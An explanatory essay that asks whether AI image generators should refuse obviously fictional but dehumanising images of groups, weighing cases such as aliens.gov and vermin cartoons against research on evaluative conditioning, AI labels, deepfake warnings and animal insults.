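# Should AI Assistants Refuse Overtly Fictional Images Meant to Build Hostility Toward Groups?

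## What these images are and why they raise a separate question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT can make pictures and short videos from typed descriptions, and the companies behind them publish rules about which requests the assistants should refuse. Public worry about these tools has mostly concerned forgery, such as a fake photograph of a riot or a cloned voice reading a speech that a politician never gave. But some harmful pictures are obviously fictional, such as those showing a group of people as rats, demons or invaders from space. The people who post them may still want viewers to fear or feel disgusted by that group. Rules against deception don't obviously cover such pictures, so whether an assistant should draw them has to be argued separately.

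A recent example is aliens.gov, which the White House launched on 28 May 2026. The website presented immigrants living in the United States illegally as the aliens in a UFO thriller, with the opening credits of *The X-Files* playing and "They walk among us" in large green letters. OPB's *The White House's new site about 'aliens' has nothing to do with UFOs* (2026) quotes the site's line "Deport them all" and reports that researchers objected to the wordplay as dehumanising. According to the Californian television station KEYT, the site also had a map of "alien encounters" (purported arrests) and asked visitors to report "suspicious aliens". The White House announced the site on X with an AI-generated animation of a UFO beaming an undocumented immigrant up over the southern border wall.

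Nobody needs a fact-checker to tell them that animation is fictional. The site was slightly misleading at first. TheWrap noted that it initially seemed to be about extraterrestrials, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the launch as an apparent bait and switch, but visitors who read on could see the real subject. The association of immigrants with space invaders might last longer, along with the fear it brings, which Just Security singled out as a strong driver of behaviour.

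### The terms

An *overtly fictional image* is a picture that an ordinary viewer can see is invented: a cartoon, a fantasy scene, an absurd video. The worry is that such images build an *affective association*, a learned link between a group and a feeling such as disgust, fear or contempt. The link need not rest on any belief about facts. A person can know perfectly well that snakes don't wear skullcaps and still feel a little of the snake when a man in a skullcap sits down on the bus. (How readily pictures create such links is an empirical question, and the bus is no evidence on it.)

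*AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025), a report from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, examined 1,326 AI-generated anti-Muslim posts from 297 accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram. Some of the pictures showed Muslims as snakes in skullcaps. This is *dehumanising imagery*, which presents people as animals, vermin, disease, demons or objects. The researchers also found violent scenes in the soft style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and judged that the style made the content palatable and even funny, especially to younger audiences. They chose accounts with a record of hateful posting, so the collection can't show how common such pictures are. They also sorted the posts by theme, not by whether a viewer could take them for real.

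A *protected group* consists of people who share a trait that a policy or law protects, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate uses a narrower category: communities historically vulnerable to structural discrimination and violence. A rule based on traits covers a picture of a dominant majority as vermin, but a rule based on vulnerability probably doesn't. The trait-based definition is more useful for asking whether an assistant treats groups alike. Under either definition, whether immigration status counts depends on the policy, so the UFO animation is a less clear example than the snakes.

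A *caricature* is a drawing that exaggerates the features of a person or a type of person, and *satire* uses ridicule to criticise a person, institution, idea or practice. Both often depict people as animals, so it can be hard to tell when an animal picture of a politician becomes an attack on a group.

A video posted on President Trump's Truth Social account in February 2026 is a test of this. It was about voting machines and ended with a brief scene of two primates with the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama. *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after backlash* (Barrow and Boak, 2026) reports that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, first defended it as "an internet meme video" with Trump as King of the Jungle and Democrats as characters from *The Lion King*. The post stayed up for about 12 hours, according to the German broadcaster DW. Leavitt's defence had some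 basis. The scene came from a longer AI video that, according to The Washington Times (2026), also featured Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, with the TV personality Whoopi Goldberg as a hippo. Biden, who is white, appeared as a primate eating a banana.

Portraying the Obamas as apes carries a racial insult that portraying Biden as one does not, because white people have likened Black people to apes since the 18th century, first to justify slavery and later to paint freed Black people as a threat. The clip showed two individuals, but Bernice King, the daughter of Martin Luther King Jr., responded on behalf of Black people as a group. Barrow and Boak quote her as saying, "We are not apes."

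Other makers leave out the individuals. Media Matters, a group that monitors American media, found AI-generated TikTok videos that used monkeys to stereotype Black people. One, captioned "Average Waffle House in Atlanta", showed a restaurant full of monkeys. It's hard to name any person, institution or practice that this clip criticises, so the claim that it is satire seems weak.

### A table for AI portrayals

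The best tool so far for placing these pictures among the other political uses of AI is a two-by-two table in *Generative Propaganda*, by Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025). They conducted 55 interviews, totaling 64 hours, with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. The fieldwork in Taiwan ran through the January 2024 election, and the fieldwork in India took place in June 2024, mostly just after the national results. In Taiwan they interviewed people they call defenders, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also interviewed creators (political consultants, influencers and advertisers).

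The defenders had prepared for deepfakes but saw relatively few. To describe what they saw instead, the researchers classified each AI portrayal of a candidate by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promoted or disparaged the candidate.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes": a cloned voice of a candidate singing, a leader with religious iconography | "Auth fakes": a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
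| Derogatory | "Deep roasts": opposition leaders face-swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deep fakes": a speech altered to include controversial statements |

Creators sometimes used a watermark or label to show that an image was AI-generated. More often, it was obvious from the style, which was either cartoonish or too glossy to be real.

Daepp and colleagues conclude that deception was neither the main reason people used AI nor the main way it had an impact. Indian creators wanted to persuade, and being open about using AI didn't hinder them. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said of one candidate's picture, "We purposefully made it more cartoony", so that viewers would know it wasn't real. He added that people who follow the narrative "do not care whether the image is real" and still get the message.

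Creators also had a defensive reason to make their images obviously artificial. A misleading portrayal could bring a defamation charge in India, and an influencer caught deceiving followers could lose the business those followers brought. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI startup, began putting a visible watermark on the company's content after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress became a national scandal. Penalties for deception, whatever good they do, therefore seem likely to make some propaganda more obviously artificial without reducing the amount of it. This is an inference from a few creators' accounts.

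The interviews are good evidence of why creators choose the cartoon, but weak evidence of how it affects viewers. The researchers interviewed experts and makers but did not study audiences, which they list as a limitation. Shrivastav was also talking about a flattering picture and, as a consultant, has every reason to believe that the product works.

Daepp and colleagues built the table for portrayals of candidates, so applying it to groups is an extension, and it fits imperfectly in a few places. Its obvious-or-hidden question concerns the use of AI, whereas an image is overtly fictional when its *scene* is plainly invented. A photorealistic fake labeled "AI-generated" counts as obvious in the table, at least until someone crops off the label. A rat cartoon that passes for hand-drawn work counts as hidden, even though it misleads nobody about the world.

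Asking whether a picture is promotional or derogatory assumes that it has only one subject. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate describes far-right AI images in Europe that set idyllic white communities beside menacing dark-skinned migrants. Such a picture flatters one group and demeans another.

The extension to groups still seems worth making, because the obvious and derogatory category then includes a different kind of image. For candidates, the category contains insult comedy, which the researchers mostly want defenders to stop mistaking for deepfakes. Defenders who have reasonably learned to worry less about this category could let through its worst images when the target is a group, such as the snakes in skullcaps.

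### Slopaganda

Researchers have also coined the word "slopaganda" for mass-produced AI propaganda. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, combined "propaganda" with "slop", the slang for unwanted AI-generated content. They define slopaganda as such content spread "in order to manipulate beliefs to achieve political ends". They note that propagandists can also redirect attention by amplifying true information, and can influence decisions without deceit. One of their examples is a news outlet that reports crimes by white citizens as "crime" and crimes by immigrants as "immigrant crime". But their definition mentions only beliefs, so on a strict reading it's unclear that the UFO animation would qualify.

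In 2026 Alfano and Klincewicz widened it. Their article for The Conversation, which the Philippine news site Interaksyon reprinted as *Slopaganda wars*, defines propaganda as communication intended to manipulate "beliefs, emotions, attention, memory and other cognitive and affective processes" for political ends. They were responding to a series of viral videos that spread during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The videos, reportedly by an Iranian team, showed Donald Trump, Satan and others as Lego figures. Alfano and Klincewicz hope no one takes the scene of Trump conspiring with Satan literally. The videos are meant "to create an association", so that viewers transfer some of their feelings about Satan to Trump.

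Other observers have reached similar conclusions. Marc Tuters, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam, says that users often share this material because it is funny, striking or trending rather than because they believe it. New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda Comes of Age* suggests that viewers look past the invented scene to an "emotional truth" they already hold. In Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025), Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media-literacy programme, describes the American government's AI images as "not designed to deceive the viewer". One of Index on Censorship's examples is a Department of Homeland Security picture of alligators wearing Immigration and Customs Enforcement caps outside a detention centre in the Everglades.

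These are interpretations by informed people, several of them about the same Lego videos, and none of them measured viewers' attitudes before and after watching. The wider definition also depends almost entirely on the word "manipulate", since a campaign advertisement with swelling music works on emotions for political ends too. Although "slopaganda" is a good name for the phenomenon, it would be a poor test for refusing a request.

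The boundary of "overtly fictional" isn't perfectly sharp either. Alfano and Klincewicz point out in *Slopaganda wars* that a joke can spread beyond its original setting and reach people who take it seriously, which scholars call context collapse. A cartoon style can also carry a plain factual lie. Swindle, in *Antisemitic AI Videos Target Children With Disney-Pixar Style to Push Holocaust Denial*, describes obviously animated videos that make false claims about history. An honesty rule, based on whether someone would come to a false belief, could apply in these cases. It applies much less clearly to a picture that is only a rat in a robe. Refusing to make that picture would have to rest on a harm rule, based on what the content does to people whether or not it deceives them.

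### Six test requests

Rules are easier to discuss with fixed examples. The six below use G for any religious group so that readers can test whether their verdict changes with the group's name. A reader who wants a different verdict for a different group has learned something about either the rule or themselves.

- Request A: a storybook drawing of rats in the religious dress of group G overrunning a granary, for a page urging G's removal.
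- Request B: a named head of government as a pig at a trough.
- Request C: a cartoon mocking a religious doctrine and its clergy.
- Request D: a museum panel showing a 1930s propaganda poster with a critical caption.
- Request E: a realistic fake photograph of members of G attacking a church.
- Request F: a cartoon that teases G's own habits, from a user who is a member of G.

Request A is the central case. It combines a protected group, vermin and a stated hostile purpose, yet it would not lead any viewer to believe something false about a granary. The storybook style also matters because the drawing can convey hostility without blood, slurs or weapons that a filter might detect.

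Request E has the same target and hostility as the rats in Request A but adds deception, so comparing the two shows what an honesty rule contributes. The comparison is imperfect because E also accuses people of a crime, while A turns them into animals. Request B keeps the animal imagery, with a pig, but targets one powerful person instead of a group, so a rule that treats A and B alike is based on the animal imagery rather than the target.

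Request C targets an idea and the people who teach it. Mocking a doctrine is different in principle from mocking believers, but clergy are believers too, and cartoonists usually depict a doctrine by drawing someone in its robes. Request D differs mainly in its purpose. The poster may be as vicious as the picture of rats, or more so, but the museum wants visitors to see how it worked. An assistant that judges only the picture can't tell the two requests apart.

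Request F changes both the speaker and the tone. Teasing a group's habits is milder than calling for its removal, so F alone can't show how much the speaker's membership in the group matters. F also relies on a statement about the user that an assistant can't check.

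## How an image that nobody believes can change feelings about a group

The worry about the rats in Request A depends on the claim that a picture can change how people feel about group G without changing what they think is true. Psychologists have studied something close to this for decades, mostly with unfamiliar faces and nonsense words. Their experiments make the claim plausible, but it is much less clear how large the effect would be for a real group, outside a laboratory, among people who already have opinions.

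### Learning to dislike by pairing

*Evaluative conditioning* is a change in how much people like one thing after seeing it together with something pleasant or unpleasant. In an example from Schmidt and De Houwer (2012), an experimenter repeatedly shows one neutral picture with a smiling face and another with an angry face. Afterwards, participants rate the one shown with the smile more highly.

To try this with a social group, a researcher would first ask participants to rate a face or group name that they feel roughly neutral about. Participants would then see it ten or twenty times beside something unpleasant, such as a wound or rotting food, with other pairs mixed in to make the purpose less obvious. A comparison group would see it beside neutral pictures. At the end, everyone would rate the face or name again on its own, because people who could still see the wound might simply be reacting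 to the wound. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) explain that the effect counts as conditioning only if the face itself has acquired the feeling.

The standard estimate of the effect's size comes from *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 214 studies. The average effect was 0.52 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread), which is moderate for experimental psychology. The effect varied a lot between studies and was larger when participants noticed which things were paired.

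Researchers disagree about whether people have to notice the pairing for it to change their feelings. In 2001 Michael Olson and Russell Fazio published a much-cited experiment suggesting that they don't. Participants watched a stream of pictures for a particular target while Pokémon characters appeared next to pleasant or unpleasant words and images. Twenty years later Tal Moran and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,478 adults. They found a small effect when they excluded people who counted as aware under the original definition, but no effect when they used any of three other definitions.

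This dispute matters less for Request A than it might seem to, because viewers would notice a rat in religious dress even though they don't believe the scene. Most conditioning experiments have tested only what happens when people fail to notice a pairing, which is different from not believing it. If noticing strengthens the effect, though, making the pairing obvious probably does little to weaken it.

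### What knowing that it's fiction would change

On the *associative* account of evaluative conditioning, seeing two things together strengthens a mental link between them, much as a dog comes to link a bell with food. A formula from research on animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, describes how the link grows:

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

V is the current strength of the link, and ΔV is the change that one more pairing produces. λ is the strongest link that this unpleasant picture can support. α reflects how noticeable the face or group symbol is, and β reflects how quickly the unpleasant picture drives learning. Each pairing closes a fixed fraction, αβ, of the gap between V and λ.

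If αβ = 0.1, λ = 1 and the link, V, starts at zero, the first pairing adds 0.1. The second adds a tenth of the remaining 0.9, or 0.09, for a total of 0.19. After n pairings, V = 1 − 0.9^n.

| Pairings | Strength of the link (V) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 |

The flattening curve roughly fits the evidence. Walther and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which the effect grew with the number of pairings and levelled off after 20. But the values are only illustrative. V isn't measured in points on a rating scale, and αβ has no established value for a cartoon and a religious group.

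Nothing in the formula represents belief. A viewer who knows that a scene is invented ends up with the same V as one who is fooled, unless that knowledge changes one of the other quantities. It might slow the learning. With αβ at 0.05, ten pairings give 0.40 and twenty give 0.64, so a propagandist could make up the loss by posting twice as many pictures, which takes little effort with an image generator. Knowing the scene is invented might instead lower the ceiling, since a storybook rat is less disgusting than a real one in the kitchen. With λ at 0.5, ten pairings give 0.33, and V never exceeds 0.5 however many pictures the viewer sees. The experiments below don't settle which of these is closer to the truth.

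On the *propositional* account, which Jan De Houwer has defended, people form a belief about what the pairing means. Someone who keeps seeing a man's face beside wounds may conclude that he is dangerous. If this account is right, knowing that a picture is fiction should weaken its effect a good deal, because the fact that an artist drew a group as rats implies nothing about the group.

Viewers who know an image is fictional can still draw conclusions from it about real people. They might infer that many people despise G, or that it is now acceptable to do so openly. Or they might decide that the artist is a bigot and feel warmer towards G. So on the propositional account, an image known to be fictional may still do harm, depending on who is looking and what they think it shows about other people.

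An experiment published by Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan in 2013 helps to separate the two accounts. Participants learned that some targets ended an unpleasant noise and others ended pleasant music. When asked directly, participants preferred the targets that ended the noise. *Implicit measures*, which infer a preference from responses such as the speed of sorting words and pictures, showed the opposite. On those measures, appearing with the noise counted against a target, even though the target ended it.

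If knowing that a picture is invented works like knowing that a target stops the noise, someone who sees the image from Request A might sincerely report no change in feeling while an implicit measure detects one. This extrapolates from noises to cartoons. It also matters whether changes on implicit measures affect what people do, and the evidence gives little reason to expect that they do.

### Labels and warnings

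Experiments in which people are told that content is fake are the most direct evidence on whether knowing this protects them, although disclosed fakes aren't quite the same as known fiction. The results depend on what exactly people are told.

Telling people that AI made something seems to do little to stop it from persuading them. In a 2025 study by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the views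 of that group moved about as much as the views of people who saw no label. The difference of 0.11 points was not statistically significant.

This is a reason to doubt that labeling where content came from would make it less persuasive. But it is weak evidence about fiction, because the label identified the author without giving any reason to think the content was false, and a sound argument for paying athletes is sound whoever wrote it.

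A warning about motive worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that such systems can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in views by about half. Telling people as well which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. A vermin cartoon on a page that demands G's removal arguably includes a similar warning, since its motive is obvious. But both studies used text, which people may find easier to argue with than a picture.

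Warnings that a video is fake reduce its influence without removing it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments between 2022 and 2024. In the first, with 175 people, some participants were warned that a video was a deepfake and then watched it show an official admitting he took a bribe. Others watched a version in which background noise hid the confession. On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), the warned group averaged 0.87 and the comparison group −0.40.

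In the warned group, 52 of the 75 people said afterwards that they thought the video was a deepfake. Their average was also 0.87, so disbelief in the warning doesn't seem to explain the result. Just over half of those 52 gave the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty.

In the second experiment, with 275 people, a specific warning removed about three-fifths of the deepfake's effect. Viewers rated Carter's guilt at 2.14 with no warning and 0.62 with a specific one, while the comparison group rated it at −0.29. The third experiment, with 223 people, used a fake video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Again, half of the participants who knew the video was fake relied on it to find her guilty.

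Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a limitation of their experiments. John Carter and the influencer are both fictional, so some participants may have been going along with the story, as filmgoers do when they call a murderer guilty without thinking that the actor killed anyone. If so, the experiments show less about susceptibility to fakes than they appear to. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, who included Clark and Lewandowsky, found the same partial protection in a much larger experiment with 1,250 people in the UK, in which a fake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, 2026). The politician was again fictional, so the larger sample doesn't remove the problem.

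*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports experiments that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a genuine political address or a manipulated one. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026) reports that viewers found the fakes far less believable than the genuine videos but still thought less of both politicians. Fact-checks lowered belief further but did not improve the politicians' reputations.

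This feeling doesn't seem to depend on belief, so this is probably the best evidence here for the worry about Request A, though the two cases aren't very close. Some viewers may have been fooled even though the average believability rating was low. The harm was also greatest among the politicians' own supporters, while people who already disliked them hardly changed. By analogy, hostile pictures of G might do the most damage among people who like G, who are perhaps the least likely to follow the accounts that post such pictures.

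In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people real and AI-generated faces, some with labels stating where they came from. The labels changed how people looked at the faces but did not detectably change a brain signal associated with emotional engagement. With only 30 people, a modest change could easily have gone undetected.

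In an earlier experiment, Eiserbeck and colleagues showed people real photographs and said that some were AI-generated. Believing that a smiling face was AI-generated largely removed the usual early emotional response to it, but this belief made no difference for angry faces. If this pattern holds more widely, telling people that a picture is fake would protect them least when the picture is threatening, which is when protection matters most.

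### Stories that readers know are invented

Novels affect what people think, even though readers know the events didn't happen. In 2000 Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported four experiments, with between 69 and 274 people each, on what happens when readers become absorbed in a story. In one story, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, including their beliefs about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Whether the researchers presented a story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference.

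This is closer to the subject in one way, since the beliefs were about a real and vulnerable group. But the murder in the story could have happened. Readers can learn from realistic fiction that such things happen, and labeling the story as fiction doesn't contradict that. They can't learn this from a picture of a storybook rat in a robe. A single picture also has little plot to absorb viewers, although a series of short videos with recurring characters might have enough.

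The influence of fiction doesn't always fade with time. In a 2007 study, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had 81 people read either a story containing false statements about the real world or a control story. The false statements shifted readers' beliefs immediately, and the shift was larger in a group that answered two weeks later. This may be because people remember a statement longer than they remember where they read it. The study measured beliefs about facts, so it can't show whether disgust lasts in the same way.

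### How long it lasts, and whether anyone acts on it

In laboratory studies, conditioned likes and dislikes can last for days or weeks. The damage to opinions of Pelosi and Buma had mostly faded within a week, but a campaign can keep showing new pictures, so the effect of any one picture doesn't need to last. Petrova reports that American participants who saw the Pelosi video twice thought even less of Pelosi, without finding the video any more believable. In other cases, repetition may also affect belief. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, found that people judged pictures they had seen before as more credible than new ones, whether the pictures were genuine or AI-generated. This finding is more relevant to the fake photograph in Request E than to the image of rats in a granary.

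Changes in feeling matter most if they change how people treat members of the group. The largest review of this question for implicit measures, a 2019 meta-analysis by Patrick Forscher and colleagues, covered 492 studies and 87,418 participants. Experimental procedures could shift implicit measures, though often by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and generally produced trivial changes in behaviour. The shifts in implicit measures did not account for changes in behaviour or in what people said they felt.

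So if a disbelieved picture mainly affects implicit measures, as the experiment with the noises weakly suggests, there is little reason to expect it to change how anyone acts. The main reservation is that most of the studies used one short session, so they can't rule out an effect from years of exposure, which is what people who worry about propaganda usually have in mind.

Weak effects on attitudes don't prove that a picture is harmless. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could have sizable effects on political behaviour, but they saw no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A cartoon might leave viewers' feelings about G unchanged and still encourage those who already hate G to act on that hatred. An experiment that measures only how much viewers like G on average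 would miss this effect.

### From the laboratory to a feed

In a laboratory, people are paid to look at every picture, and the faces are unfamiliar, so they have no existing opinion to overcome. On social media, people scroll past pictures, and they mostly already have opinions about the groups in the news and follow accounts that reflect those opinions. They also meet members of these groups, or see them in other contexts, without their being paired with anything unpleasant.

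We can represent those meetings in the associative formula by setting λ to zero. With αβ still at 0.1, the link loses a tenth of its current strength at each meeting, so ten uneventful meetings would reduce it from 0.65 to about 0.23. Hofmann and colleagues did find weaker effects after participants saw the neutral item again on its own. The people to worry about may be those who never meet anyone from G, because they don't get this correction.

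*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of the gap between an experiment and ordinary life. The researchers built a chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another stayed neutral. At the end, some users of the neutral version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

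Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, Velez and colleagues found shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it, while those in the covert group might have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among covert-group users who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was about 0.10, which is still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

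The experiment tested text about an economic policy, not images, and it did not measure feelings about any group of people, so its numbers can't be applied to Request A. The explanation for the small effect might still be relevant. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument because the chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment to make it, and most of those who did see it got a passing remark.

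A social media feed can show people a picture at any time. Futurism's *AI für England* reports on research led by Beatriz Buarque of the London School of Economics, who examined hundreds of racist social media posts. AI-generated posts made up a small share but averaged more than three times the views of the others. The view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and the posts may have reached people who already agreed. But a popular cartoon seems less likely than the chatbot to be limited by a lack of exposure.

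The passing remark is a better analogy for a picture that someone scrolls past, since both are slight. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to mention basic income heard more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger. This is weak evidence against the idea that many exposures make up for each one being weak. Yet when Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot slanted in favour of it, attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Attention seems to matter more than the number of exposures, at least for text. A striking or funny picture may get more attention than a remark about basic income.

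Klincewicz and colleagues reply to this sort of evidence that tiny effects can still change an election when a message reaches hundreds of millions of people. The arithmetic is right, but it requires an effect that is reliably above zero and always in the same direction. Nobody has shown that for overtly fictional pictures, and some viewers recoil from the artist instead. Klincewicz and colleagues also argue that repeated stories can create a lasting chain of associations, such as "Mexico = crime = bad", which people then act on. They present this as a plausible consequence of what psychologists know about memory, without an experiment of their own.

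### Experiments with AI-made pictures of groups

Very few experiments from 2025 or 2026 test how AI-made pictures of an outgroup affect viewers. Most research on such pictures documents who makes them and how far they spread. For example, ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) describes how the party Alternative für Deutschland uses AI-generated images that present immigrants as a threat to "native" Germans, but it does not establish how those images affect the people who see them.

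The closest experiment used flattering pictures. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) found that people who had seen AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to photographs of real job candidates than people who hadn't. The AI faces averaged 5.75 for attractiveness on a seven-point scale, against 2.99 for the real ones, so the real candidates presumably looked worse by comparison. Synthetic pictures can therefore change how people judge real individuals who don't appear in them. But comparison works in the opposite direction from association, so people who had spent a week looking at monsters in skullcaps might find a real man in a skullcap reassuringly ordinary.

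A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show some people hostile cartoons about a real group for a few weeks and show others harmless cartoons of the same group. They would check that everyone knows the scenes are invented, then measure feelings and behaviour a month later. But if the worry is correct, the experiment would make some participants more hostile to the group, and an ethics board might reasonably object.

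## What dehumanising pictures and hostile jokes have been shown to do

Until someone runs that test, the nearest evidence comes from research on animal comparisons and hostile jokes, most of which used words instead of pictures. There is strong evidence that pictures of a group as vermin express hostility. There is moderate evidence that animal insults make their audience more hostile, at least for a few minutes in an experiment. The evidence that such pictures contribute to violence is suggestive at best.

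### Measuring whether people see others as less than human

The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two ways of dehumanising people. *Animalistic* dehumanisation denies them the qualities that separate humans from other animals, such as civility, refinement and rationality. *Mechanistic* dehumanisation denies them qualities typical of humans, such as warmth and emotional depth, which makes them seem like machines. The rats in Request A are an example of animalistic dehumanisation. A picture of G's members as a row of identical robots would be mechanistic, and a filter that looks only for animals would miss it.

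Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015), in *The Ascent of Man*, describe a study in which Italians denied Haitians the first set of qualities and Japanese people the second. In both cases, participants who denied the qualities more strongly tended to be less willing to help that country's earthquake victims.

Studies like this one infer dehumanisation from ratings of personality traits. Kteily and colleagues asked about it directly. They showed people the popular drawing of evolution, in which an ape-like figure gradually becomes an upright modern human, and asked them to place various groups along it on a scale from 0 to 100. According to Northwestern University's *How Americans see Muslims* (2015), 1,065 Americans placed Muslims about 12 to 15 points below Americans. In a smaller British sample, the gap was more than 20 points.

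Across seven studies in three countries, these placements predicted hostile attitudes even after accounting for ordinary prejudice. After the Boston Marathon bombings and an attack in Woolwich, London, they strongly predicted support for torture and retaliatory violence.

But Americans also placed Arabs lower in the days after the Boston bombings, so a frightening event can lower the ratings. The link with support for torture doesn't show whether the low ratings or the support came first. Some people may also use the slider to insult a group without believing anything about its evolution. Johnson (2023) found that the ratings depend partly on which groups are listed. When participants' own group wasn't listed, they gave lower ratings to groups that stood out from the rest.

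So the scale is good evidence that likening people to apes expresses hostility, but poor evidence about what causes it. Whether an animal comparison is hostile depends on what people associate with the animal and on who is drawing whom. Over (2019) points out in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* that American revolutionaries drew themselves as a rattlesnake on the Gadsden flag, whereas propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis snakes. Calling a group dolphins or pandas would be odd but not very offensive.

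### Ape words and a police beating

The best-known experiment on how animal associations affect judgments of real people comes from Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, in *Not Yet Human* (2008). A computer flashed words at white male students, too briefly for them to notice. Some got words for apes, such as "gorilla", and others got words for big cats, such as "panther". They then saw a mugshot of either a Black man or a white man, followed by a two-minute video of police officers beating a suspect. Finally, they rated from 1 to 7 how justified the violence was.

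| Suspect | After big-cat words | After ape words |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.90 | 3.88 |
| White | 3.13 | 2.86 |

The ape words raised the rating by about one point when students thought the suspect was Black, and made no reliable difference when they thought he was white. People see big cats as more violent than apes and more closely tied to Africa, so neither association explains the result. The students' implicit bias against Black people didn't explain it either. In a separate study, only 9% of students said they knew of a stereotype of Black people as apelike, hardly more than the 6% who claimed to know of one that Black people like to whisper.

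The analysis covered 115 students, or about 29 per cell of the table. Effects this large from groups this small often shrink when someone repeats the experiment, and PubMed, the main index of medical research, doesn't seem to list a direct replication. In a 2014 follow-up, *The essence of innocence*, Goff and another team reported that the association between Black people and apes predicted racial disparities in police violence towards children. This finding is a correlation, so it supports the idea that the association matters but doesn't confirm the experiment.

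Flashed words also differ from a cartoon. The words activated an association that centuries of racist imagery had already established. A drawing that compares a group to an animal it has never been linked with might have less effect. The same kind of picture may therefore harm one group more than another, which is a difficulty for a rule that promises to treat all groups alike.

### Whether animal insults increase hostility

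Enock and Over (2023), in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, used two fictional political parties as targets to avoid the effects of real groups' histories. In each of two experiments, 208 British adults read quotes from voters about the parties. The quotes were similar, but only those about one party included animal words such as "vermin", "rats" and "cockroaches". Participants then said how far they would support measures against each party, such as restricting its funding or petitioning to dissolve it.

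In the first experiment, support for these measures averaged 58.2 out of 100 for the party with the animal insults and 47.3 for the other, a difference of 0.52 standard deviations. The insults led participants to rate the party's members lower on good traits and higher on bad ones, including bad traits that only humans have, such as being corrupt, but not to see them as less human. The drop in good-trait ratings accounted for about 55% of the variation in how much more harm participants endorsed, while changes in perceived humanness accounted for almost none. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) reports the same pattern for punishment.

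The comparison quotes had no other insult in place of the animal one. The experiment shows that adding "they are rats" to a criticism does damage, but adding "they are crooks" might do just as much.

*Animalistic dehumanisation as a social influence strategy* (Quiamzade and Lalot, 2023) came closer to testing this. In 2011 the researchers stopped 81 men in the street in Switzerland and gave each one of three versions of a reader's letter about Roma beggars having breakfast. In the first, the beggars were "barking away" and ate like beasts. In the second, they chatted and ate in an unsophisticated manner, and in the third they were considerate. All the men then read an article by a human rights lawyer defending Roma beggars.

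After the lawyer's article, men who had read the animal version were still less willing to see a Roma former beggar become their manager or earn more than they did. Their willingness averaged 3.62 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.63 for the unflattering human version and 4.93 for the flattering one. They were also less willing to have Roma beggars as neighbours (3.55, against 4.00 and 4.61). The version they read had no detectable effect on their support for government help.

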